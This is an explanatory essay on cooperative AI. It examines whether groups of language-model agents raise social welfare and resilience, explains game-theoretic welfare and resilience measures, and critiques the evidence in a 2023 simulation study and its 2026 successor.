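# Do groups of language-model agents promote social welfare and resilience? The claims and the evidence

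## What does it mean to say that AI agents promote welfare and resilience?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a vast body of writing. Developers turn an LLM into an LLM agent by having it choose actions repeatedly instead of answering a single question. They give it instructions and a memory of earlier steps, and sometimes tools such as a web browser or the means to make payments. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another's results. The agents can be language models, simpler programs, people or a mixture. Examples include a market where software agents buy services for their owners and a junction where self-driving cars meet human drivers.

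Some researchers hold that LLM agents can benefit groups of agents. *Emergent Cooperation and Strategy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2023), published in the journal *Electronics*, makes the strongest published version of this claim, describing the potential of LLMs to "facilitate cooperation, enhance social welfare, and promote resilient strategies". Social welfare measures how well off a group is as a whole, usually as the sum of its members' payoffs. A resilient group maintains or recovers its well-being after a shock, such as a loss of resources or the arrival of a destructive newcomer. The word "potential" is a hedge, and the language model in the simulation behind the claim only advised simple rule-following agents. Even so, de Zarzà and colleagues suggest applications to climate change, public health and economic inequality.

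### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that AI agents promote welfare and resilience can mean at least four things: that LLM agents cooperate with each other, that their advice makes others cooperate, that groups containing them recover from shocks, and that people in general end up better off. Any of these could be true while the rest are false.

In this literature, an agent cooperates with other agents when it gives up some benefit to itself to help the group, and defects when it takes the selfish action. An agent that shares information when it loses nothing by sharing might still lie when lying would benefit it more, so researchers put agents in situations where defecting benefits them and count their choices. The results apply only to the models tested. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, describes current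 LLMs as "very accommodating and not very strategic", whereas *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off games.

The rules of the interaction can also produce cooperation that an observer might credit to the agents. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* distinguishes changing the agents, for instance by instructing them to be considerate, from changing the interaction so that even an agent that cares only about its own payoff does better by cooperating. If agents keep a promise because a contract fines them for breaking it, much of the cooperation is due to the contract. Comparing the same agents with and without the contract would show how much.

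An LLM might defect in every game it plays and still give advice that leads others to cooperate. To show this, researchers need to measure the behaviour of those who receive the advice and compare it with a control run that is identical except that nobody gets advice. Cooperation in a group rises and falls for many reasons, such as members copying successful neighbours, so without the control researchers can't tell how much of a change is due to the advice. De Zarzà and colleagues chose not to make this comparison. A second control, with advice from a trivial fixed rule such as "do whatever most neighbours are doing", would also be useful for checking whether the language model adds anything.

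To test whether a group recovers from shocks, researchers have to disturb it at a known moment and measure how well it was doing before, how far it fell and how much it regained. They then have to do the same to a comparable group without LLM agents. High cooperation without a shock doesn't show resilience, because a prosperous group can still be fragile, for instance if all its members run on one model and make the same mistake at once. A group can also be stable but badly off, as when all its members defect both before and after the shock.

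The claim about people in general requires the most evidence, because it has to account for everyone the agents' actions affect, including people who take no part. Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms others outside the group. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the familiar examples of firms that coordinate their prices and students who share answers during an exam. Both are successes if we measure only the participants' own payoffs. Tewolde therefore wants evaluations to identify who benefits and who is harmed. Points in a simulation can show this only if the researchers have included the outsiders, and even then someone has to show that the points correspond to something that happens to people.

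### Two games in which selfishness pays

Much of the evidence comes from social dilemmas: situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if everyone does. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects under separate questioning, each of whom can stay silent or testify against the other. Two players choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs:

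| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Every entry in the table follows from one rule. Each player starts with 1 point, and when a player cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2.

If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting therefore earns A exactly 1 point more whatever B does, and game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who each look after their own payoff will both defect and get 1 each, for a total of 2. Mutual cooperation would have brought a total of 4. Cleverer players with the same aim would still defect, and an adviser that correctly tells each player how to earn the most, given what the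 other does, will tell both to defect.

Other papers use different numbers. Dafoe and colleagues, for example, give a lone defector 1.5, two cooperators 1 each, two defectors 0 each, and a lone cooperator −0.5. The order of the payoffs makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone defector does best, followed by two cooperators, then two defectors, then a lone cooperator.

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. In the three-player version, each player has 1 point and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The pot is worth one and a half times the total contributed, and all three players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. A free-rider is a player who keeps the point and still takes a share of the pot.

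| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

Each contributed point becomes 1.5 points, but the contributor gets only 0.5 back. A player who contributes a point therefore loses half a point whatever the other two do, while each of them gains half a point, so defection dominates again. When the group plays several rounds, the third player adds a difficulty that two-player games lack, because a contributor who punishes a free-rider by withholding the next contribution also hurts the other contributor.

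Dominance is enough to solve these two games, but in many games no action is best against everything the others might do. For those, theorists use the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection goes from 2 to 3. The outcome with one cooperator and one defector is not one either, because the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches falls from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in the game. The public goods game also has only one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. A player who contributed alone would drop from 1 to 0.5.

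An equilibrium can be good or bad for the group, and some games have one of each. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Hunters may miss the better one because each doubts that the other will hunt stag, and a believable message can remove that doubt. Such a message doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is sure that the other will cooperate still earns more by defecting. Cooperation there requires a change to the game itself, such as a binding contract or the prospect of meeting again.

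In both dilemmas above, every additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff, so outcomes rank in the same order whether a researcher counts cooperators or adds up payoffs. In other games the two rankings can differ. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, Dafoe and colleagues give both players 1 if both swerve; if only one does, the swerving driver gets 0.5 and the other 1.5. The total is therefore 2 whether one driver swerves or both do.

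### Cooperative AI as a field of research

These questions belong to a young field called Cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues, nearly all of them at DeepMind, set out its programme in a paper for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They defined the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argued that machine learning had concentrated too much on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and there is no reason to cooperate. By a rough keyword count, 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, against 2% in economics papers. They also argued that most real situations leave some room for joint gains, and that many are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties'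 interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The Cooperative AI programme covers agents that can cooperate and tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software. It seeks progress in four areas: understanding what others want and will do, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions, meaning the norms and formal rules that support cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish this from AI alignment, which tries to make a machine's preferences match what its user intends. Cooperative AI deals instead with relations among several parties whose interests all count. An agent can be aligned with its own user and still defect against other agents and their users.

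Dafoe and five co-authors took the argument to a wider audience in a comment in *Nature* in May 2021. They held that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), a summary from Larson's university, Waterloo. The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The foundation's mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". Larger backers have since entered the field, with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA joining the foundation in a 2026 call for proposals that offers grants of up to $1 million. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a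 Multi-Agent World*, notes that most present-day cases still involve teams of agents under a single actor, but systems that mix the agents of different actors are beginning to appear. Social dilemmas matter most in these mixed systems, because a single owner can instruct a whole team to pursue the joint result.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that if this programme produces large and widely distributed gains in cooperative skill, those gains will tend, on balance, to improve people's welfare. They reason that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that if the skill spreads widely, these benefits will plausibly outweigh the harm to those left out. The same research may also make agents better at threats and deception, but Dafoe and colleagues expect mutual gains in these skills largely to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They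 also point to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

The argument from wide distribution is the most persuasive of these, but it doesn't hold if only large firms can afford the most capable agents. Dafoe and colleagues call its strength an open question that depends on the social context. They also concede that the cancelling-out argument works better for skills that move wealth around than for skills that destroy it, although they expect deterrence to restrain many of the destructive ones. The argument from history is the weakest, because the survival of large states is little evidence of how their subjects and neighbours fared. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that the ability to understand other agents can be used for deception and manipulation, and that not all advances in the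 field may benefit everyone.

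## How are social welfare and resilience measured?

### Welfare

De Zarzà and colleagues use the most common measure of welfare, the sum of payoffs, and calculate it at each point in a run. Other papers divide the sum by the number of agents. The sum and the average rank outcomes in the same order while the group's size is fixed, but they can disagree when newcomers join, because an extra member can raise the total while everyone gets less. Adding payoffs also treats a point as worth the same to every player, which researchers can stipulate in a game but can only assume about people.

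Totals from different games aren't comparable, because each game has its own scale. Tewolde and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the payoffs before they combine games:

rescaled welfare = (average payoff − average if all defect) ÷ (average if all cooperate − average if all defect)

Universal defection then scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If one cooperates and the other defects, the average payoff is 1.5 and the rescaled welfare is 0.5. A single player's score can fall outside this range. The lone defector gets 3, which rescales to 2, and the lone cooperator gets 0, which rescales to −1. A model with a negative score has done worse than if everyone had defected.

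Many studies also report the cooperation rate, the share of agents that cooperate. It is simple to calculate but is easily mistaken for welfare. The Trust Game, another of the dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues use, shows how much the two can differ. Its payoffs are the same as if an investor and a trustee each started with 4 points. The investor can give its 4 points to the trustee, which receives 16. The trustee can give the investor half of all the points it then holds. Both choose at the same time, and investing and sharing are the cooperative actions.

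| Who cooperates | Investor gets | Trustee gets | Cooperation rate | Sum | Rescaled welfare | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 0% | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the trustee | 6 | 2 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Only the investor | 0 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 100% | 20 | 1 | 1 |

If the investor starts to cooperate and the trustee doesn't, the sum rises from 8 to 20, but the investor drops from 4 points to 0 and becomes the worst-off player. This outcome has the same sum and the same rescaled score as full cooperation. The cooperation rate is also a poor measure here, because it is 50% whether only the investor or only the trustee cooperates, even though the group gains 12 points in the first case and none in the second.

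The last column of the table uses the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to describe how unequal incomes are. To compute it, researchers take the difference between every player's payoff and every other player's, ignore the signs, and add the differences up. They then divide by twice the number of players times the total payoff. The result is 0 when everyone has the same, and subtracting it from 1 turns it into a measure of equality:

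equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × N × total payoff)

Here Rᵢ is the payoff of player i and N is the number of players. When the investor has 0 and the trustee has 20, the difference of 20 appears twice in the sum, once for each player, for a total of 40. Dividing this by 2 × 2 × 20 = 80 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and an equality of 0.5.

When one player takes everything, equality in a group of N players is 1/N, the lowest score the group can reach. That is 0.5 in a pair and 0.2 in a group of five, so equality scores from groups of different sizes should be compared with care. The direction of the scale also varies between papers. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports the Gini coefficient itself, where a lower value means a more equal group.

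Equality also doesn't measure how much there is to share. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of five LLM agents manage a shared resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. A full lake can yield 50 tons a month indefinitely, but once the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can fish any more. Fishing at that sustainable rate for twelve months would bring in 600 tons. Piatti and colleagues define efficiency as the group's total catch divided by 600 tons, capped at 100%.

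In the study, groups running on Claude 3 Haiku used up the resource in the first month. The five agents had taken an average of 20 units each, so their efficiency was 100 ÷ 600, or 16.7%, and their equality was 91%. Groups running on GPT-4o, the most successful model tested, lasted about nine months on average, with an efficiency of 55% and an equality of 94%. The equality scores alone would give little sign that the Claude 3 Haiku groups had exhausted the resource so early.

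Piatti and colleagues therefore report several measures, which also include the number of months the resource survives and how often agents take more than a sustainable amount. They follow Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, who argue in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have mixed incentives. Their four measures are the sum of rewards, Gini-based equality, sustainability and peace. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so a group that strips the resource early gets a low value. Peace counts the time steps in which agents are not sitting out because another agent has tagged them.

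All of these measures cover players only. In one version of the game by Piatti and colleagues, the agents own factories that pollute a shared river, and the gains they record are the factories' output. Anyone else who uses the river has no payoff in the game, so fouling their water costs the group nothing on any of the measures. (A later section takes up harm to outsiders.)

Measures of welfare inside the game also depend on who counts as a member of the group. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) put a program that harvests without restraint into groups of people and groups of LLM agents. Equality fell slightly when the members could talk to each other, probably because they kept the program away from the food, according to Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues. If so, the index counted the program as a member, and equality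 fell because the group defended itself successfully.

### Scoring a group's response to a shock

To measure resilience, researchers have to follow a group's welfare over time. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) propose a score for this in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. They define cooperative resilience as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to cope with events that threaten its joint welfare. Coping includes foreseeing an event, preparing for it, withstanding it, recovering from it, and being able to "transform", or change as a result of it. They test the score on Commons Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from trees. Apples grow back faster when more are left on the tree, and a tree picked bare disappears for good. One of the shocks they use is the sudden removal of apples.

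The researchers begin by choosing indicators of the group's well-being. The 2025 study uses four: the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, the equality of consumption, and satiation, which reflects how long agents wait between apples. Every indicator has to rise when the group does better, so inequality and hunger would have to be inverted before they could be included in the score.

They then record each indicator with the shock and in a baseline without it, and divide the first value by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the group is doing as well as the baseline, and 0.5 means half as well. The ratio can exceed 1 if the group does better after the shock than the baseline.

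The run after the shock falls into two phases. The failure phase lasts from the shock to the indicator's lowest point, and the recovery phase lasts from there to a chosen endpoint, typically the end of the run. The score for one indicator is an average over the whole run, in which each phase counts in proportion to its length:

score = (t + F × f + G × g) ÷ (t + f + g)

Here, t is the number of steps before the shock, f and g are the lengths of the failure and recovery phases, and F and G are the group's performance in those phases relative to the baseline. Each step before the shock counts as 1. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues took this formula from a 2014 engineering paper by B. M. Ayyub on systems exposed to several kinds of hazard.

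Suppose that a run has 100 steps and the shock comes at step 20. The number of apples then stands at half the baseline for 20 steps, and at 0.9 of the baseline for the remaining 60. (A real curve would slope, but flat stretches keep the arithmetic simple.) The score is

(20 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 60) ÷ 100 = (20 + 10 + 54) ÷ 100 = 0.84.

Because the steps before the shock count in full, a late shock looks milder than an early one. If the same shock came at step 120 and the same 80 steps followed, the score would be 184 ÷ 200 = 0.92, although the damage would be identical. A group that lost everything at step 20 of a 100-step run and never recovered would still score 0.2. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs in which the shocks come at the same relative time.

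The last step combines the indicators. Suppose that a second indicator, say equality, scores 0.4. The ordinary average of 0.84 and 0.4 is 0.62. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead, which divides the number of indicators by the sum of their reciprocals:

2 ÷ (1/0.84 + 1/0.4) = 2 ÷ (1.19 + 2.5) ≈ 0.54.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest values, so a group can't make up for a collapse in one indicator by doing well in the others. With three indicators at 1 and a fourth at 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.78 and the harmonic mean 0.31. This makes sense if the indicators measure things the group can't do without, but it also lets one indicator decide the result, even if the researchers chose it badly. In the 2025 study, two of the four indicators, apples and trees, describe the state of the orchard, and none measures how much anyone ate.

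When a run contains several shocks, the 2024 paper adds a step before combining the indicators. It averages the scores for two successive shocks and multiplies the average by 1 plus the change between them, keeping the result between 0 and 1. A group that scores 0.6 after the first shock and 0.8 after the second gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is higher than its score after either shock. In the reverse order, it gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. This step is meant to reward groups that learn from a shock, in line with the word "transform" in the definition. However, the size of the bonus is a matter of choice, and the bonus can lift a group that faced three shocks above a similar group that faced two. The scores for individual shocks are a better measure of how much welfare a group kept.

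### A slip in the printed formula

The example above treats F and G as average ratios. The 2025 paper instead prints F as the integral of the ratio over the failure phase (the ratio added up step by step) and G as the same integral over the recovery phase. The formula then multiplies each by the length of its phase, so each phase's length is counted twice.

In the example, the printed version gives F = 0.5 × 20 = 10 and G = 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the score is (20 + 10 × 20 + 54 × 60) ÷ 100 = 34.6. A run in which the shock had no effect would score 40.2. But Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues state in the same paper that a score of 1 indicates alignment with the undisturbed baseline, which is true only if F and G are averages over time.

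The 2024 definition avoids this problem because Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues divide the area under the group's curve by the area under the baseline curve over the same phase. The resulting ratio equals 1 when the shock has no effect, and multiplying it by the length of the phase gives the right weight. The 2025 formula doesn't divide by the length of the phase, as it should.

The follow-up paper *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) repeats the printed formula. In one of its experiments, with runs of up to 2,000 steps and a shock at step 300, the average scores lie between 0.27 and 0.89. If time is counted in steps, the printed formula would give an undisturbed 2,000-step run a score of more than 700. The published scores look like time averages, so the mistake is probably in the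 text, not the calculations. Anyone programming the score would still do better to use the 2024 version than the later papers.

Even after this correction, the measures differ slightly because the 2024 paper divides one total by another, while the later papers average the ratios at each moment. If the baseline is 10 apples in the first half of a phase and 2 in the second, and the disturbed group has 5 and then 2, dividing the totals gives 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, while averaging the ratios of 0.5 and 1 gives 0.75. The two methods agree whenever the baseline is constant, as it is in the 2025 study.

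### The choice of baseline

The 2024 paper compares each group that undergoes a shock with the same kind of agents run without it. This is a sensible way to measure how much the shock harmed that group, but a poor way to rank different groups, because a group that does badly before a shock has little to lose.

Dividing the number of apples a group has after a shock by the number it has in a normal run can make overharvesters look more resilient. For example, a group that overharvests in the apple game might keep about 10 apples on the trees in a normal run and have 9 after a shock, a ratio of 0.9. Another group might keep 50 and have 30 after the shock, a ratio of 0.6. The first group has the higher ratio but less than a third as many apples after the shock.

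Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues faced this problem in 2025 when they compared groups of people with groups of agents built on GPT-4, each with and without the ability to communicate. The four kinds of group behaved differently even without a disturbance, so the researchers built one baseline for all of them. For each indicator, they averaged five runs of each kind of group, took the median of each average curve over time, and then took the median of the four resulting numbers. They used this constant as the denominator of every group's ratio for that indicator.

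With a shared baseline of 30 apples, the overharvesters in the example score 0.3 and the other group scores 1. That ranking is more reasonable, but the score now mixes how well off a group is in general with how well it copes with a shock. The second group has lost 40% of its apples, yet it scores the same as a group that sits exactly on the baseline and loses nothing. A prosperous group can therefore score high without recovering. Because the shared baseline is a median, adding a fifth kind of group to a study could also change every group's score. Both versions of the score are informative if researchers publish each group's undisturbed level next to it, because readers can then separate the two effects.

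The 2026 follow-up describes the opposite of the overharvesting example. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the resilience score to rank sample runs, derived reward functions from the rankings and used those functions to train new agents. Several of the resulting policies had high resilience scores because the agents preserved the apples and ate very little. This would be expected if the baseline was the agents' own undisturbed behaviour, since agents that already eat little have little to lose when conditions worsen. After that, the researchers also looked at how much reward the agents collected, how often someone took the last apple, and how much the results varied between runs.

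As further limits, they mention that the score requires full knowledge of the state of the game and of when the shock began. Both are easy to get in a simulation, where the researchers cause the shock themselves. Outside a simulation, they would first have to detect the disturbance and then estimate how the group would have fared without it. A simpler alternative is to report ordinary measures with and without a shock, as Piatti and colleagues do when they add a greedy newcomer to a fishing community. This shows how much the group lost in catch, equality and survival time, but not how fast it recovered.

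### Robustness as a change in the cooperation rate

De Zarzà and colleagues measure something much simpler under the name of robustness. In words, they define it as the system's ability to maintain its level of cooperation in the face of shocks or disruptions. Their formula takes the cooperation rate in the current round, subtracts the rate in the round before, and divides by the rate in the round before:

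robustness = (rate now − rate one round ago) ÷ rate one round ago

A positive robustness value shows only that cooperation rose between two rounds. If cooperation rises from 60% to 63%, robustness is 0.03 ÷ 0.60 = 0.05, whether or not a shock has just hit the group, because no term in the formula refers to a shock. The formula also has no baseline, so an upward trend that was already under way would raise the score.

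The formula also gives odd results for groups that do maintain their cooperation. A group that holds steady at 90% through a severe shock scores 0, and so does a group stuck at 10%. A group that falls from 60% to 30% and returns to 60% in the next round scores −0.5 and then +1, an average of +0.25, even though it ended where it began. The formula also does not measure welfare, because it contains only the cooperation rate. In the Trust Game, a group with one cooperator throughout could go from 8 points to 20, or from 20 to 8, and its robustness would be 0 in both cases.

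## What did the 2023 study that claimed both benefits show?

De Zarzà and colleagues tested their measures on a simulated network of 100 agents, each of which either cooperates or defects. The agents are simple rule-following programs. At set intervals they query GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, which recommends an agent's next move based on what its neighbours are doing. The underlying theory is called Extended Coevolutionary Theory, "coevolutionary" because each agent adapts to others that are also adapting.

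### How the advice enters a decision

In the theory, an agent left to itself shifts its strategy a little in whichever direction raises its own payoff. The adviser then pulls the result towards its recommendation:

next strategy = (1 − β) × (current strategy + α × slope) + β × advice

The slope is how fast the agent's payoff changes as it cooperates more, and the learning rate α sets the step size. The weight β ranges from 0, where the agent ignores the language model, to 1, where it does whatever the model recommends.

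Suppose the strategy is a probability of cooperating, currently 0.5, and α is 0.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1 point, so the slope is −1 and the agent's own learning lowers the probability to 0.4. If the advice is to cooperate (a value of 1) and β is 0.25, the new probability is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. Advice to defect (a value of 0) would give 0.3. If the advice is to cooperate every round, the probability settles at 0.7, where the advice raises it by as much as the agent's own learning lowers it. A program that always printed "cooperate" would have the same effect, so a rise in cooperation under this rule is not evidence that the adviser understands the situation.

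De Zarzà and colleagues also propose a version in which β shrinks as the language model's confidence falls. With a confidence of 0.5, the effective weight in the example drops to 0.125 and the new probability is 0.475.

In the simulation as the paper describes it, agents choose between two strategies instead of adjusting a probability, and an agent switches to cooperation when at least 60% of its neighbours cooperate. The learning rate of 0.1 is now the chance that an agent adapts at all. Agents differ in risk aversion, social preferences and learning ability, and they are connected by economic, social and informational links that form and disappear during a run. The paper gives no value for β, no prompt and no payoffs, so readers can't tell how much the advice counted or even whether the agents were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

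### The reported numbers

Half the agents cooperate at the start. The main results come from runs with different intervals between consultations:

| Rounds between consultations | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 63% of agents cooperate at the end; social welfare is 2442.3 |
| 30,000 | After a shock, welfare changes by 1819 and cooperation by 5% |
| 33,000 | Nine snapshots of cooperation: 57, 49, 49, 45, 60, 58, 57, 53 and 55% |

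The increase from 50% to 63% could be due to chance, because 63% is a single reading from a population whose cooperation fluctuates widely. In the last row, cooperation moved up and down by as much as 15 percentage points during the run and finished slightly below the first snapshot. Repeated runs would show whether the increase is real, but de Zarzà and colleagues report none and give no error bars.

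The welfare figure is even harder to interpret. It comes to about 24 points per agent, but whether that is high or low depends on the payoffs. Without a starting value, we can't tell whether welfare rose. Even a rise might have little to do with cooperation, because an agent that gains links plays more games and can collect more points.

The intervals don't fit the paper's stated run length of 500 rounds. An agent that consults the language model every 10,000 rounds or more would never do so in a run that short, except perhaps at the start. The runs in the figures may have been much longer. Or the interval may count updates by individual agents, since 100 agents make 50,000 updates in 500 rounds. In that case, an interval of 10,000 would allow five consultations and an interval of 33,000 would allow only one, so the language model would have very little opportunity to affect anything.

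De Zarzà and colleagues give the arrival of defectors and changes to the network as examples of shocks, but don't specify which they used, when it occurred or how large it was. They present the changes of 1819 and 5% as achievements, so both are presumably increases. If the group was better off after the shock, the shock may have been mild, or the points may simply have accumulated as the run went on. A run without the shock would have shown how cooperation and welfare changed in its absence. The robustness formula from the previous section can't replace that comparison, since it only compares one round with the next.

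### The run without a language model

Showing that the language model helped requires comparing the system with and without it. De Zarzà and colleagues decided against this comparison and varied the consultation interval instead. They say this gave them a better view of how the model's advice and the agents' own learning interact, and that a direct comparison might obscure these evolving relationships.

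Varying the interval is a reasonable way to study how the size of an effect depends on the dose, provided everything else stays the same and the researchers measure the same thing at each dose. But the published results give a different measure for each of the three intervals: a final state, a change after a shock and a series of snapshots. The researchers could also have done a run with β at 0 alongside the interval experiment, since the theory explicitly allows that value.

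The omission matters more because the agents could have become more cooperative on their own. De Zarzà and colleagues observe that the advice promoted cooperation especially when most of an agent's neighbours were already cooperating. The 60% rule makes an agent cooperate without any advice in nearly the same situation.

### What the two theorems prove

The paper also contains two theorems, which its authors describe as a strong foundation for understanding the potential benefits of the advice. Theorem 1 states that a two-player game with finitely many strategies has a Nash equilibrium. It explicitly leaves out the language model and the agents' learning, which reduces it to a result that John Nash published in 1950. The printed proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to functions with a single output, although a player can have several best responses. The result still holds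 because Kakutani's theorem covers that case. However, an equilibrium doesn't guarantee welfare, as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows.

Theorem 2 does include a language model, but an idealised one that has access to both players' payoffs and recommends whatever maximises player 1's expected payoff, given player 2's strategy. The theorem's conclusion, that player 1 can't do better than follow the recommendation, is true but only restates this assumption. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that assuming an all-knowing adviser is an oversimplification.

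A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns one player's payoff, so it can't support the claim that advice raises social welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, an adviser of this kind leads both players to defect, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If the agents in the simulation were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma and GPT-3.5-turbo steered them towards cooperation, its advice was also not the kind that Theorem 2 describes.

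De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is simplified, that its assumptions about agents and networks may not capture real situations, and that a different language model, or a different way of using it, might change the outcome. They recommend adding empirical data and comparing models. They don't list the lack of a run without advice as a limit.

### Did the later work fill the gap?

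Members of the team have kept developing the idea. In *LLM-Driven Social Influence for Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), de Curtò i Díaz and de Zarzà i Cubero had language models spread narratives that nudge agents towards cooperative behaviour, such as repopulating rural areas. The closest successor to the 2023 simulation is Coevolutionary Generative Societies, a system de Curtò and de Zarzà present in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (2026). It is much better documented, with published payoffs, a defined shock and several comparisons without a language model.

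Forty agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their network neighbours for 50 steps. At every step, the language model Llama-3.3-70B proposes a move for each agent, then criticises the proposal in a second call. Each agent then adjusts its tendency to cooperate, with a weight of 40% on imitating neighbours who earn more, 35% on its own payoff per link and 25% on the advice. The advice also directly influences the agent's current move. At step 30, the researchers set six agents' tendency to cooperate to zero.

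The table shows averages over the last ten steps for the full system and some of the alternatives, with one run for each:

| How agents decide | Language model | Cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | 72.8% | 15.92 |
| Full system | Yes | 59.5% | 14.48 |
| Averaging the neighbours' strategies | No | 49.5% | 13.44 |
| Choosing at random | No | 49.3% | 13.46 |
| Imitating neighbours who earn more | No | 11.3% | 7.95 |

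Q-learning is a standard method for a program to learn from experience which action brings the highest reward in each situation. De Curtò and de Zarzà call it an idealised upper bound, because they chose by hand what information the learner would receive. That caveat is fair, but a simple program without a language model still produced more cooperation and higher payoffs than the full system.

They describe the gap of 10 percentage points between the full system and neighbour-averaging as the premium from the language model's advice. But the full system differs from averaging in other ways too, and later in the paper they attribute the gap to the advice and the payoff-based learning together. Separating the two would require running the full system with only the advice switched off, and none of the published runs does this. This comparison was missing in 2023 and is still missing, although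 the 2023 study's successor comes closer to it.

The best evidence that the advice had an effect comes from a test in which de Curtò and de Zarzà varied how much agents trust it. As they raised the average trust from 0.10 to 0.65, final cooperation rose from 49.3% to 82.8%. Although each setting had only one run, an increase this large and steady is unlikely to be due to chance. But Llama consistently recommended cooperation in the early part of the main run, so a fixed recommendation to cooperate might have worked as well. The software even treats an unreadable answer as a recommendation to cooperate.

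When the adviser was DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B instead, cooperation ended at 33.8%, well below the level agents reached by choosing at random. The paper's discussion wrongly places all four tested models above the 49.5% reached with neighbour-averaging. The most likely explanation for the lower cooperation is that these two models recommended defection more often. Since the effect depended on the model, the claim that "language models promote cooperation" is too general even for this one simulation.

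Only one comparison covers ten random starting points, and both versions in it use a language model. The agents follow the full rule in one version and the advice alone in the other. Final cooperation was nearly the same, at 60.8% and 59.6%. The clearest difference was that cooperation fluctuated far more under the full rule, which de Curtò and de Zarzà interpret as adaptability.

The shock results can also be read as showing that the full system lost a larger share of its cooperation than the advice-only group. In the run described in detail, the advice-only group fell from 55% cooperation to 50% and was back at 52.5% two steps later. The full system fell from an average of 68% just before the shock to a low of 45%, and it averaged 59.5% over the last ten steps. It still cooperated more in absolute terms, but it kept about 88% of its earlier level, against 95% for the advice-only group.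 Its reported recovery time of eight steps is the time until cooperation first came within 5 points of its earlier level, whether or not it stayed there. After a shock to 30% of the agents, the full system didn't get back within 5 points before the run ended.

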